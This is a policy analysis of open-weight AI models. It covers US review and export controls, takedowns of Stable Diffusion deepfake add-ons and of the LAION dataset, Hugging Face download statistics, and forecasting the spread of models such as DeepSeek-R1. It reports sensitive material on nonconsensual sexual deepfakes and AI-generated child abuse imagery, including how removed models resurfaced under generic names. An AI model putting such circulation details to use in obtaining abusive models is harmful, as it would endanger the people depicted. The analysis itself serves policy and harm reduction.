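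In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, to review open-weight models. The agency received 332 comments and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each risk, and restrict access only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

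Restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, so NTIA wanted officials to measure the gap between open and closed models, which it called the "policymaking runway". It acknowledged that evidence of harm might emerge only after a release, so officials would have to act quickly, based on what closed models can do. The senators took 102 days just to send their questions about LLaMA, and NTIA's review took nine months, which is longer than the present gap between open and closed models in cyber capabilities.

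The scope of the review was a weakness too. Biden's order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have excluded the LLaMA model behind Alpaca. NTIA recognised the problem, noting that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 already beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. It also said that takedown requests are more likely to work against large models, which people tend to run in commercial data centres, than against small ones.

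As of early December 2026, the federal government still does not generally restrict the publication of weights. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the plan, that it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the details. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese news agency, reports that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

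The government has acted more forcefully on closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how on 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner's access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Meta could not have obeyed such an order for LLaMA even in the second week after its release, because the weights had already leaked.

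Industry wants the exemption to last. In July, 32 companies and organisations, including Meta and OpenAI, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. They conceded that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). In December, the Business Software Alliance also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

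In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the government should not only leave developers alone but also make safer open-weight models a national priority, partly because most of the capable ones are now Chinese. The models' origin also limits what any American vetting scheme could achieve. US government testers assessed Kimi K3 before the planned publication of its weights, which is the kind of monitoring NTIA had in mind, but the decision to publish belonged to Moonshot, a Chinese company.

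## Stable Diffusion and deepfake add-ons: what takedowns removed

The main removals for the image generator Stable Diffusion came 21 to 30 months after its release, whereas Meta sent its first takedown requests for LLaMA within two weeks of announcing the model. By then people had downloaded add-ons for depicting real people about 15 million times, and many were using such tools to make sexual images without consent. The removals covered a training set, a base model and a large collection of add-ons, with different results for each.

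### An open image model and its add-ons

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI developed it with the company Runway and a German university group, and published its weights on 22 August 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a leading competitor, ran on OpenAI's own servers, where filters could block requests for nudity or for named people. Anyone could run Stable Diffusion at home without filters. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5, which became one of the most popular.

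These models were not very good at depicting a particular person until users customised them, usually with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that changes what a base model produces. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA training leaves the model's own weights fixed and produces a compact correction to them. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the correction might be the product of a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table, so the file stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A LoRA can therefore be as small as a few megabytes, while the base model takes up several gigabytes. Many LoRAs teach a model an artistic style. Others, trained on as few as 20 photographs of one person, make it depict that person.

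### Counting the add-ons

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how many models of real people were available for download. They began with Civitai, a site where uploaders tag the image models they share, and used its public interface to collect the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. In an initial check, they had found that almost all models with this tag were meant to produce realistic images of identifiable people.

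The researchers found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Four in five were LoRAs. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians, but 14 were adult film performers and 13 were internet personalities. The collection also included a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, so the tag did not guarantee that the person was famous. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single model, and one had shared 975.

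The first of these models appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched. In December 2024 users uploaded almost 2,400, compared with an average of about 1,300 a month over the whole period. Uploads had jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open-weight image model that was cheap to customise. An adoption curve fitted to the previous 21 months would not have predicted this jump, which probably came from the new base model rather than further spread of the old one.

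Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluding those with few downloads. They classed 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 per cent of the Flux variants as deepfake models. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these deepfake models and Hugging Face hosted 197. Women were the subjects of 96 per cent of the deepfake models.

The study did not establish how many of the models were used to make sexual images. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had more explicit tags. But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The rule also applied only to the example pictures on the site, not to what a model could produce. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not count privately shared models or the pictures made with each download.

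### Three removals

| Removal | Time since release | What disappeared | What remained or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B training set, December 2023 | 21 months | The whole set for eight months, and 2,236 suspect links for good | A cleaned set, and every model trained on the old one |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, August 2024 | 22 months | Runway's official page | A copy on the same site within nine days |
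| Models of real people on Civitai, May 2025 | Up to 30 months | At least 50,000 models | More than 5,000 on Hugging Face by July |

In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the web. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other models. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared the pictures with records of known child sexual abuse images and used software to find further candidates, which outside organisations verified. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), his report, describes many hundreds of known abuse images in the set. LAION withdrew the set in December 2023 and stressed that it had distributed only links to images (LAION, 2023).

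The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 suspect links from the version released in August 2024, including 1,008 that Thiel had identified. That is about one link in 2.6 million. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new version and delete the same entries, but nobody could force them to. The cleaning did not change existing models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Even a model trained on the cleaned set might produce abuse images, because image generators can combine concepts they have learned separately.

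Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the same week that LAION released its cleaned dataset. Stanford had called an older, lightly filtered Stable Diffusion the most popular model for explicit imagery, and IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes version 1.5 as particularly implicated in child abuse images. Runway's stated reason was that it had planned to retire research models it no longer maintained. Hugging Face had earlier received a takedown request over whether Runway or Stability AI held the rights. It flagged the dispute in a discussion headed *Report* and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

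By 7 September, users had put a copy of version 1.5 on the same site under almost the same name. Early in 2025, Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads a month for version 1.5. In November 2025 Hugging Face still showed 2.36 million for the copy. The decline may be due more to newer models than to Runway's decision. But the removal broke software that loaded the model from its old address. In 2025 a user asked for help in *\[License Agreement Error\] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, and someone replied with the address of the copy.

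Civitai's removal was much larger. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that the site deleted at least 50,000 models. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai first stopped people earning money from content depicting real people and made it harder to find. On 22 May 2025 it banned such content altogether, including harmless pictures. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), says that specialist payment partners would not continue talks until Civitai made the change, which it had to complete that week.

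404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users saved some of the models. They began organising when Civitai first mentioned the payment companies' demands, and worked faster once it announced the ban and gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. By July, more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted. They had been given generic names, so users could not find them by searching the site for a celebrity and needed a separate index. Many creators had moved to another site, Tensor.Art, but in July it also restricted such models because of payment companies (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

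A tenth is the minimum share that survived, because the figure covers one site and only the copies that a reporter could trace. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links to 1,451 sexual models that 4chan users had shared. Nearly all the links led to one archive, where 63 per cent of the models had been deleted from their original site at least once. This shows that deleted models remain in use, but it doesn't give a survival rate, because the researchers counted only links that still worked.

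### Abuse after the removals

No one has measured how many sexual deepfakes people made before and after Civitai's ban. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, an analysis of 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan thread between June and November 2025. Mentions of models, guides and file-sharing services rose briefly in July and August, then declined. The researchers suggest that the ban may have moved some of this activity to 4chan. But their data begin after the ban, so they have no baseline, and MrDeepFakes, a prominent marketplace for sexual deepfakes, had also closed that May.

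The same study shows how much casual users depend on others. Of 26,523 requests for images or tools, only 3.7 per cent received a reply that supplied one, though the true share is probably somewhat higher because the researchers' software missed some replies. Some people who could not get images from others learned to make them. Of 172 named users who posted images, 71 had first taken part in some other way, and 40 of those had been in contact with someone who taught newcomers.

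By early 2026 the victims were often private individuals. In 41 days on a 4chan board for such requests, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, of which 56 per cent depicted people who were not celebrities. They compare this with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from where researchers looked, because MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets. Technology also contributed, because some newer tools need only one photograph of the victim instead of a LoRA of that person. Civitai's ban therefore protected famous women, whose likenesses were available as ready-made files, much more than it protected classmates or colleagues.

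Old models were still in heavy use. Cui and colleagues attributed 42 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, using a commercial detector that estimates which model made an image. Two-thirds of the videos came from Wan, an open-weight video model. Wan's developers reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, but users can fine-tune the model to produce it.

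Figures for child sexual abuse images come mainly from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed. Its analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. In the first half of 2026, the analysts found 6,310 AI-generated still images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Reports from British children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them rose from 397 in all of 2025 to 420 in six months. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that not all of these necessarily involved AI.

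The IWF explains in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its totals depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports, so they are not estimates of everything in circulation. The totals still give no sign that the earlier removals reduced this kind of abuse. The offenders the IWF observes on the dark web prefer open models that run offline, because they fear that hosted services will identify them. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 models for making abuse images on a single forum, where Civitai and Hugging Face cannot remove them.

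### Laws against images and tools

The United States has mainly legislated against publishing the images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the act does not cover the people who supply models and instructions. Producing AI-generated child sexual abuse images is already illegal, but as of March 2026 no federal law explicitly banned models made for that purpose.

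Britain has gone further. The Online Safety Act 2023 prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one of an adult without consent. In February 2025 the government proposed banning AI models designed to generate child sexual abuse images. By October 2026 it was illegal to adapt a model for this purpose or distribute such a model, and developing one was punishable by up to five years in prison (Pandey).

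There is no evidence yet that these laws have reduced the number of images, and the British ban on models is too recent to evaluate using the IWF's figures. Medeiros and colleagues found that many 4chan users knew about the laws but were not worried. Some moved their most extreme material to encrypted groups, believing American law did not apply there. The laws have influenced companies more visibly. Civitai partly attributed its ban to new regulation in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

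### Is late takedown worth the effort?

The argument that takedowns are futile is that every removal left usable copies, and capable misusers know where to find them. Runway's withdrawal supports this view almost completely, because its model was back within days on the site people already used, under a recognisable name. Civitai's ban also came after the 15 million downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

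Defenders of takedowns reply that most people who abuse these tools are not very capable or persistent. Suppose ten skilled users make 100 images each and 1,000 casual users make five each. A takedown that stops 60 per cent of the casual users and none of the skilled ones would halve the total, from 6,000 images to 3,000. Nobody has measured the real proportions, but casual users probably account for a large share. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using "nudify" tools on classmates. When xAI's chatbot Grok made altering photographs easy, users generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to a report that Cui and colleagues cite.

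These examples also show the weakness in the reply, because the students and Grok's users did not need to download a model. An app or chatbot generated the images for them. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial nudification apps on Reddit, and some services charge as little as six cents an image. For a casual user, these are adequate substitutes for anything Civitai deleted. Takedowns from model-sharing sites are most useful against people with intermediate skills, who can follow a guide and run a model at home but rely on someone else to make the LoRA. Stopping casual users requires action against apps, app stores and payment services, which can still work years after a model's release.

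Checking models before they go online would help more than deleting them afterwards. Civitai prohibited realistic models of children and had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found no realistic models of children there, although the site hosted tens of thousands of adults' likenesses. But enforcement has to continue. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched search terms associated with sexual deepfakes or child abuse images. A matching term doesn't prove what a model is for, but moderators can start by checking the models that match.

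Late takedowns are therefore worth doing against image abuse, because each time a casual user gives up, someone may be spared harm. They would be much less useful against a model that could help one skilled person cause a disaster.

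## What Hugging Face download records show about the speed of spread

Download counts, which supplied much of the evidence about Stable Diffusion's add-ons, are also the most detailed public record of how language models spread. Most come from Hugging Face, which had more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to its autumn report. A popular language model can pass 400,000 downloads in its first week and several million in its first month. These counts are a much weaker measure of how many people download a model, because a "download" is only a request for a file, and software makes many of those requests.

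### What the hub counts

A model on Hugging Face is a repository, or folder, that may split the weights across dozens of files. To avoid counting each file separately, the hub normally counts requests for one small file, such as config.json, which describes the model's structure. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for this file counts, even a HEAD request, which retrieves details about the file without downloading it. A program that checks daily whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add 365 downloads a year without transferring the weights again. For GGUF, the format in which most people run quantised copies at home, the hub counts every file, so someone who copies a whole repository containing ten compressed versions registers ten downloads.

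Hugging Face's standard download figures include repeat requests by the same user. Many companies test their software automatically whenever they change it, and each test may request a model again, so downloads can far exceed the number of users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), using August 2026 figures, reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model used for searching text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 7 million a day. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022, and none from 2026.

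Other practices make the counts too low. A cloud company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers from that copy. People can also get models from other hubs, such as the Chinese site ModelScope, or from a torrent, as many of LLaMA's first users did. In September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which tracks open models, showed only 6,400 downloads for a preview of Tencent's Hy4. Yet users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, were running 1.9 trillion tokens a day through the preview.

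The best evidence on the size of the overcount comes from Hugging Face's internal records. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to count at most one download per user per day between June 2020 and August 2025. It reports 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models, excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* gives a raw total of 36.45 billion by October 2025 for just fifty accounts, more than sixteen times as many. The two extra months cannot explain the difference.

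Automated traffic falls mostly on old, small models, so it would be wrong to divide every model's count by sixteen. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, which the popular program vLLM downloads for its own tests, although hardly anyone uses the model for anything else. For many of their analyses, they therefore ignore downloads of models more than a year old. This is sensible for measuring popularity, but it would hide continued use of an old model for abuse, which was common with Stable Diffusion.

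### The ATOM Report's record of 1,500 models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It excludes image generators and models that only classify or index text, because these can dominate the totals while having little effect on technical progress. Hugging Face provided monthly download figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since then, Lambert and Brand's own program has recorded every public model's running total once a day. For most other developers, the record has no monthly figures before July 2025.

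Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the older figures using a test based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a model's daily download counts. If the middle half lies between 1,000 and 1,400, the range is 400, and a cutoff set 2.5 times the range above 1,400 would flag any day above 2,400. This catches a faulty program that requests the same file a million times. It could also remove a real surge in downloads after a launch, which researchers would need to see to measure how fast a model spreads.

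They did not filter the figures from August 2025 onwards, so part of the later growth may come from the change of method. Their totals for American, Chinese and European models rise sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Elsewhere they give a total of over 3 billion for all the models they track. If the filter had removed the extra billion downloads, and all of them dated from before March 2025, the unfiltered total would have risen from about 1.3 billion to 3 billion, little more than double. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the sixfold figure is not a safe basis for a forecast.

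A user who saved models' all-time download counts every day reported that they sometimes went down, in the Hugging Face forum post *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. When that happens, calculating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next gives a negative number.

The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the growth rate, because the same method applies to every country. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million.

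### How fast individual models spread

Small models are cheap to run and popular in automated tests, so raw totals make almost any large model look like a failure. Lambert and Brand correct for this by sorting models into seven size classes and calculating a Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the total number of downloads model m has t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest total at the same age among the leading models in m's size class, b. Lambert and Brand used the tenth-highest total instead of the average because one very popular model can badly distort an average. For models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, C₁₀ is 24,000 downloads after 7 days, 84,000 after 14, 500,000 after 30 and 1.5 million after 60. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, so its RAM was 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8.

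| Model | Parameters | Downloads after 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | RAM after 7, 30 and 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek OCR | 3 billion | 302,000 | 4.3 million | 12.8 million | 12.7, 8.6, 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million | 19.2, 13.1, 21.7 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 229 billion | 93,000 | 246,000 | 372,000 | 4.2, 1.2, 0.8 |
| GLM-5 | over 250 billion | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million | 5.9, 20.2, 7.4 |
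| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |

GLM-5 and DeepSeek OCR had almost the same number of downloads after a month, but GLM-5's RAM was more than twice as high because large models usually attract fewer downloads. RAM is useful for spotting a large model that is spreading unusually widely, but it is a poor measure of exposure to misuse. MiniMax M2.1's RAM fell from 4.2 to 0.8 while its downloads quadrupled, and the copies people had already downloaded did not disappear.

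These figures also show that most downloading happens after launch. For the 1-to-5-billion-parameter class, the tenth-place download count after a week is less than 5 per cent of the count after a month. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained 10.3 million downloads in its first 90 days and another 11.2 million in the next 90. However, Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring report that engagement peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. Both patterns can be true if enthusiasts try a model at once and companies then build it into software that keeps downloading it.

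DeepSeek V3.2 shows how unreliable forecasts from early download data can be. It had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, and Lambert and Brand class it as underperforming. But in their list for 23 May 2026, when the model was less than 180 days old, it had 16 million, the fourth-highest total among the largest models. About 96 per cent of those downloads came after the first 90 days, a surge that a curve fitted to the first three months would have predicted only by chance. The record does not show whether people or automated systems caused it.

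### Who makes and distributes the copies

A model also spreads through derivatives, which other people usually publish. In August 2026 Hugging Face had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and Alibaba's Qwen account had published 54 of them (The AI Wire). If Alibaba had withdrawn everything on that account, more than 99 per cent of these ready-to-run copies would have stayed online.

Longpre and colleagues describe the people who compress, adapt and repackage models as a new layer between developers and users. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in compressed form, received 16.4 per cent of downloads. DeepSeek's account received 9.6 per cent and Qwen's 4.6 per cent. An adoption curve for a developer's own repository can therefore omit much of the spread, which may include the part that matters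 most for opportunistic users, who need a version that runs on an ordinary computer.

Lambert and Brand exclude GGUF files and similar conversions from their count of derivatives. They want to measure how often people build something new on a model, and conversions would inflate that number. The exclusion is unhelpful for questions about misuse, because an amateur may first gain effective access through a conversion.

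Counts of derivatives vary widely with the definition. Hugging Face's spring report gives more than 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 counting every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Constellation Research quotes the hub's August figure of 151,448, with 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, and by the end of November the total had passed 170,000. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). The hub's own figures suggest fairly steady growth, at least between August and November. But Alibaba keeps adding models to the family, so steady growth for the family does not mean that any single model attracts new derivatives at a constant rate.

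Derivatives also go uncounted when the uploader does not name the original model, and someone sharing an uncensored variant may prefer not to. Spam inflates the count. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024. Automation is a growing problem. Software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, according to Hugging Face's autumn report.

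In August 2026, 1.5 per cent of the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face received 99.2 per cent of all downloads. That is about 44,000 repositories, few enough for a hub to check with automated tools and some human review. Hugging Face's spring report suggests even greater concentration, with 49.6 per cent of downloads going to the top 200 models. This appears to be a misreading of Longpre and colleagues, who give the same percentage for 2,875 models, each of which was in the top 200 in at least one week.

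The concentration of downloads in a few models helps moderators only where the most downloaded models also cause the most harm. That is probably true of casual image abuse. But 86 per cent of models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads, and one of those could still give a capable group everything it needs.

### How hardware slows effective access

Weights are useful only to someone who can run them, and the best open models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 requires at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that data centres use for AI. If each rented for $3 an hour, an eight-hour day would cost about $1,500. Few hobbyists would pay that, but a criminal group expecting a large ransom might.

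Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent. Even among the language models Lambert and Brand studied, about three quarters of downloads are of models below 10 billion. Large models have become more common without replacing small ones. Hugging Face's spring report puts the mean size of a downloaded model at 827 million parameters in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

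These shares exaggerate how much size slows a popular model's spread, because there are many more small models than large ones and automated tests use small ones more often. Hugging Face used Lambert and Brand's data to compare only the leading models in each size class, and found that those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion. That gap is modest, given that the larger models can need hardware costing tens of thousands of dollars.

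Compression makes large models easier to run on ordinary computers. A model with 27 billion parameters normally takes up 54 gigabytes. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a version that uses about 1 bit per weight, takes up 3.9 gigabytes and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. At that speed, a 200-word email takes about six seconds to generate, compared with 45 minutes for LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi in 2023. People downloaded this version 633,000 times in 30 days.

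Compression cannot yet do the same for the largest models, because they still need too much memory. The biggest open model of early and mid-2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters. It would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight and about 350 gigabytes even at 1 bit, many times what a normal laptop has. The file format is no longer an obstacle, since volunteers have converted models of this size for llama.cpp.

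People without the hardware can use a hosting company, as Hy4's users on OpenRouter did. They get the capability immediately but give up their privacy, so the need for hardware mainly slows *private* use.

How long an amateur has to wait depends on the open-closed gap and the further time until a comparable open model fits on a home computer. Recent estimates of the gap roughly agree. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at 2 to 5 months, based on a combined ranking of several tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

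The gap between open models and the leading model varies by subject. In one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 per cent of the tasks, compared with 74 per cent for the leading model. In a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, while the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and most other open models scored below 10 per cent. An average based mainly on programming tests would therefore underestimate the window for a danger that depends on scientific skill.

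Estimates for consumer hardware are much rougher. Toner's rule of thumb is that a capability takes a couple of years to go from needing a cluster to running on a laptop. If that is right and open models trail closed ones by about four months, most of an amateur's wait comes after a comparable open model exists. A group that can rent accelerators skips most of that wait. The rule may now overestimate the delay, since developers have become much better at compressing models and training small ones, so a defender should not plan on two years.

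### Using the records to study misuse

Capable misusers need only one copy of a model, so an adoption curve adds little to the publication date as a guide to when they could have it. Hugging Face does not record what share of downloaders are capable misusers, and even the total number of downloaders is uncertain. The 429,000 downloads of gpt-oss-120b in its first week could represent 200,000 people or 20,000.

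The records are more useful for studying spread among opportunistic users, who depend on versions that others have prepared. Upload dates show when the first quantised copy appeared. Tencent, for instance, published official quantised copies of its 299-billion-parameter model Hy3 within eleven days of the model's release. Downloads of small, ready-to-run versions then roughly indicate how quickly the model is reaching people with ordinary computers. Researchers can also identify the accounts that distribute most of the copies. A developer should contact those accounts first about a dangerous flaw.

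Download records can also help to evaluate an intervention afterwards. When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, monthly downloads of the replacement copy showed that demand had moved there. If a developer published a corrected model and daily requests for the old one fell from 10,000 to 500, that would be good evidence that most software and ordinary users had switched. The remaining 500 requests might come from forgotten automated tests or from people who wanted the flaw, and the figures would not show either group's use of saved copies.

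Better access to download records could remove some of this uncertainty. Longpre and colleagues were able to exclude repeat downloads because Hugging Face shared its internal records. The company also sells some organisations anonymised logs of each request for their own models. A developer could use these logs to count how many separate users downloaded a flawed version and how many of them later downloaded the corrected one. If Hugging Face published similar counts for derivatives, outsiders could check whether a takedown had reduced the number of people obtaining a model, but the counts would not show how those people used it.

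## DeepSeek-R1 in 2025: a fitted adoption curve and its forecast

Forecasting how far a model will spread requires a formula that turns a few weeks of download data into a later total. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed one from research on scientific citations. They used 20 days of data to predict that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release, but it had 10.9 million after almost eight months.

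### R1's first weeks

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) reported that R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The licence terms let anyone use, alter and sell R1, and train other models on its answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained to imitate R1's answers.

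| Date | Days since release | Downloads of DeepSeek's own models | Downloads of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 27 January 2025 | 7 | 540,000 (eight models) | 2.5 million (over 550 models) |
| About 28 January | 8 | 0.8 million | 3.2 million (over 600) |
| About 29 January | 9 | about 1 million | over 4 million (700) |
| 2 February | 13 | 2 million | over 6 million (over 800) |
| 17 September | 240 | 10.9 million (R1 alone) | no figure |
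| 23 May 2026 | 488 | 24.8 million (R1 alone) | no figure |

The first four rows come from Florent Daudens, who posted running counts on Hugging Face as fdaudens. Other people's versions accounted for about four-fifths of the downloads in the first week, and many were quantised copies. The most popular, a compressed version of one of the smaller models, had about a million downloads, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's eight originals together.

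On two successive days, fdaudens reported that total downloads had grown by 30 per cent since the day before. Extrapolating that rate from the 5 million downloads he counted around 29 January would have given 14 million by 2 February, but the total he posted that day was about 8 million.

The two later figures are from Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and from Lambert and Brand. By these figures, R1 averaged about 45,000 downloads a day in its first 240 days and about 56,000 a day in the next 248. Newer models had overtaken it by then, so some of the later downloads probably came from software that requests the same files repeatedly.

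### The citation curve

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, wanted to predict how many citations a scientific paper would eventually receive. They started from three assumptions. People are more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited, interest in any paper fades with age, and some papers are more attractive than others. Multiplying the three effects gives the rate at which a paper gains citations:

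rate at time t = λ × P(t) × (c + m)

Here c is the number of citations so far, and P(t) is a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and then declines slowly. Adding up the citations over time gives the formula that Bhandari and colleagues adapted:

c(t) = m × (exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

| Symbol | Meaning for a scientific paper | Meaning for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| c(t) | Citations by time t | Fine-tuned versions by time t |
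| m | Average number of references in a new paper, set to 30 | A scaling constant, set to 1 |
| λ (relative fitness) | Attractiveness compared with other papers | Attractiveness compared with other models |
| μ (immediacy) | How long interest takes to peak | The same |
| σ (longevity) | How slowly interest fades | The same |
| Φ | The cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 | The same |

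As time passes, Φ approaches 1, so the final total is m × (exp(λ) − 1), which depends only on λ once m is fixed. The other two parameters determine how quickly the curve approaches that total.

Bhandari and colleagues chose m = 1 because a fine-tuned model has no equivalent of a list of references. This simplifies the formula, but it also means their values of λ aren't directly comparable with those for papers. For example, a final total of about 1,100 requires λ = 7 when m is 1, but only about 3.6 when m is 30. They also measured time in months instead of years, since people fine-tune new models within weeks.

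### Why the first months say little about the total

Suppose a model has λ = 7, μ = 1 and σ = 1, with time in months. After one month, Φ is 0.159, the exponent is 1.11, and the formula gives exp(1.11) − 1, or about two derivatives. The first column of figures below continues this calculation, and the other two show what happens if λ is 8.

| Time since release | λ = 7, μ = 1, σ = 1 | λ = 8, μ = 1, σ = 1 | λ = 8, μ = 1.17, σ = 1.08 |
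|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 months | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 months | 43 | 74 | 43 |
| 12 months | 677 | 1,718 | 1,219 |
| Final total | 1,096 | 2,980 | 2,980 |

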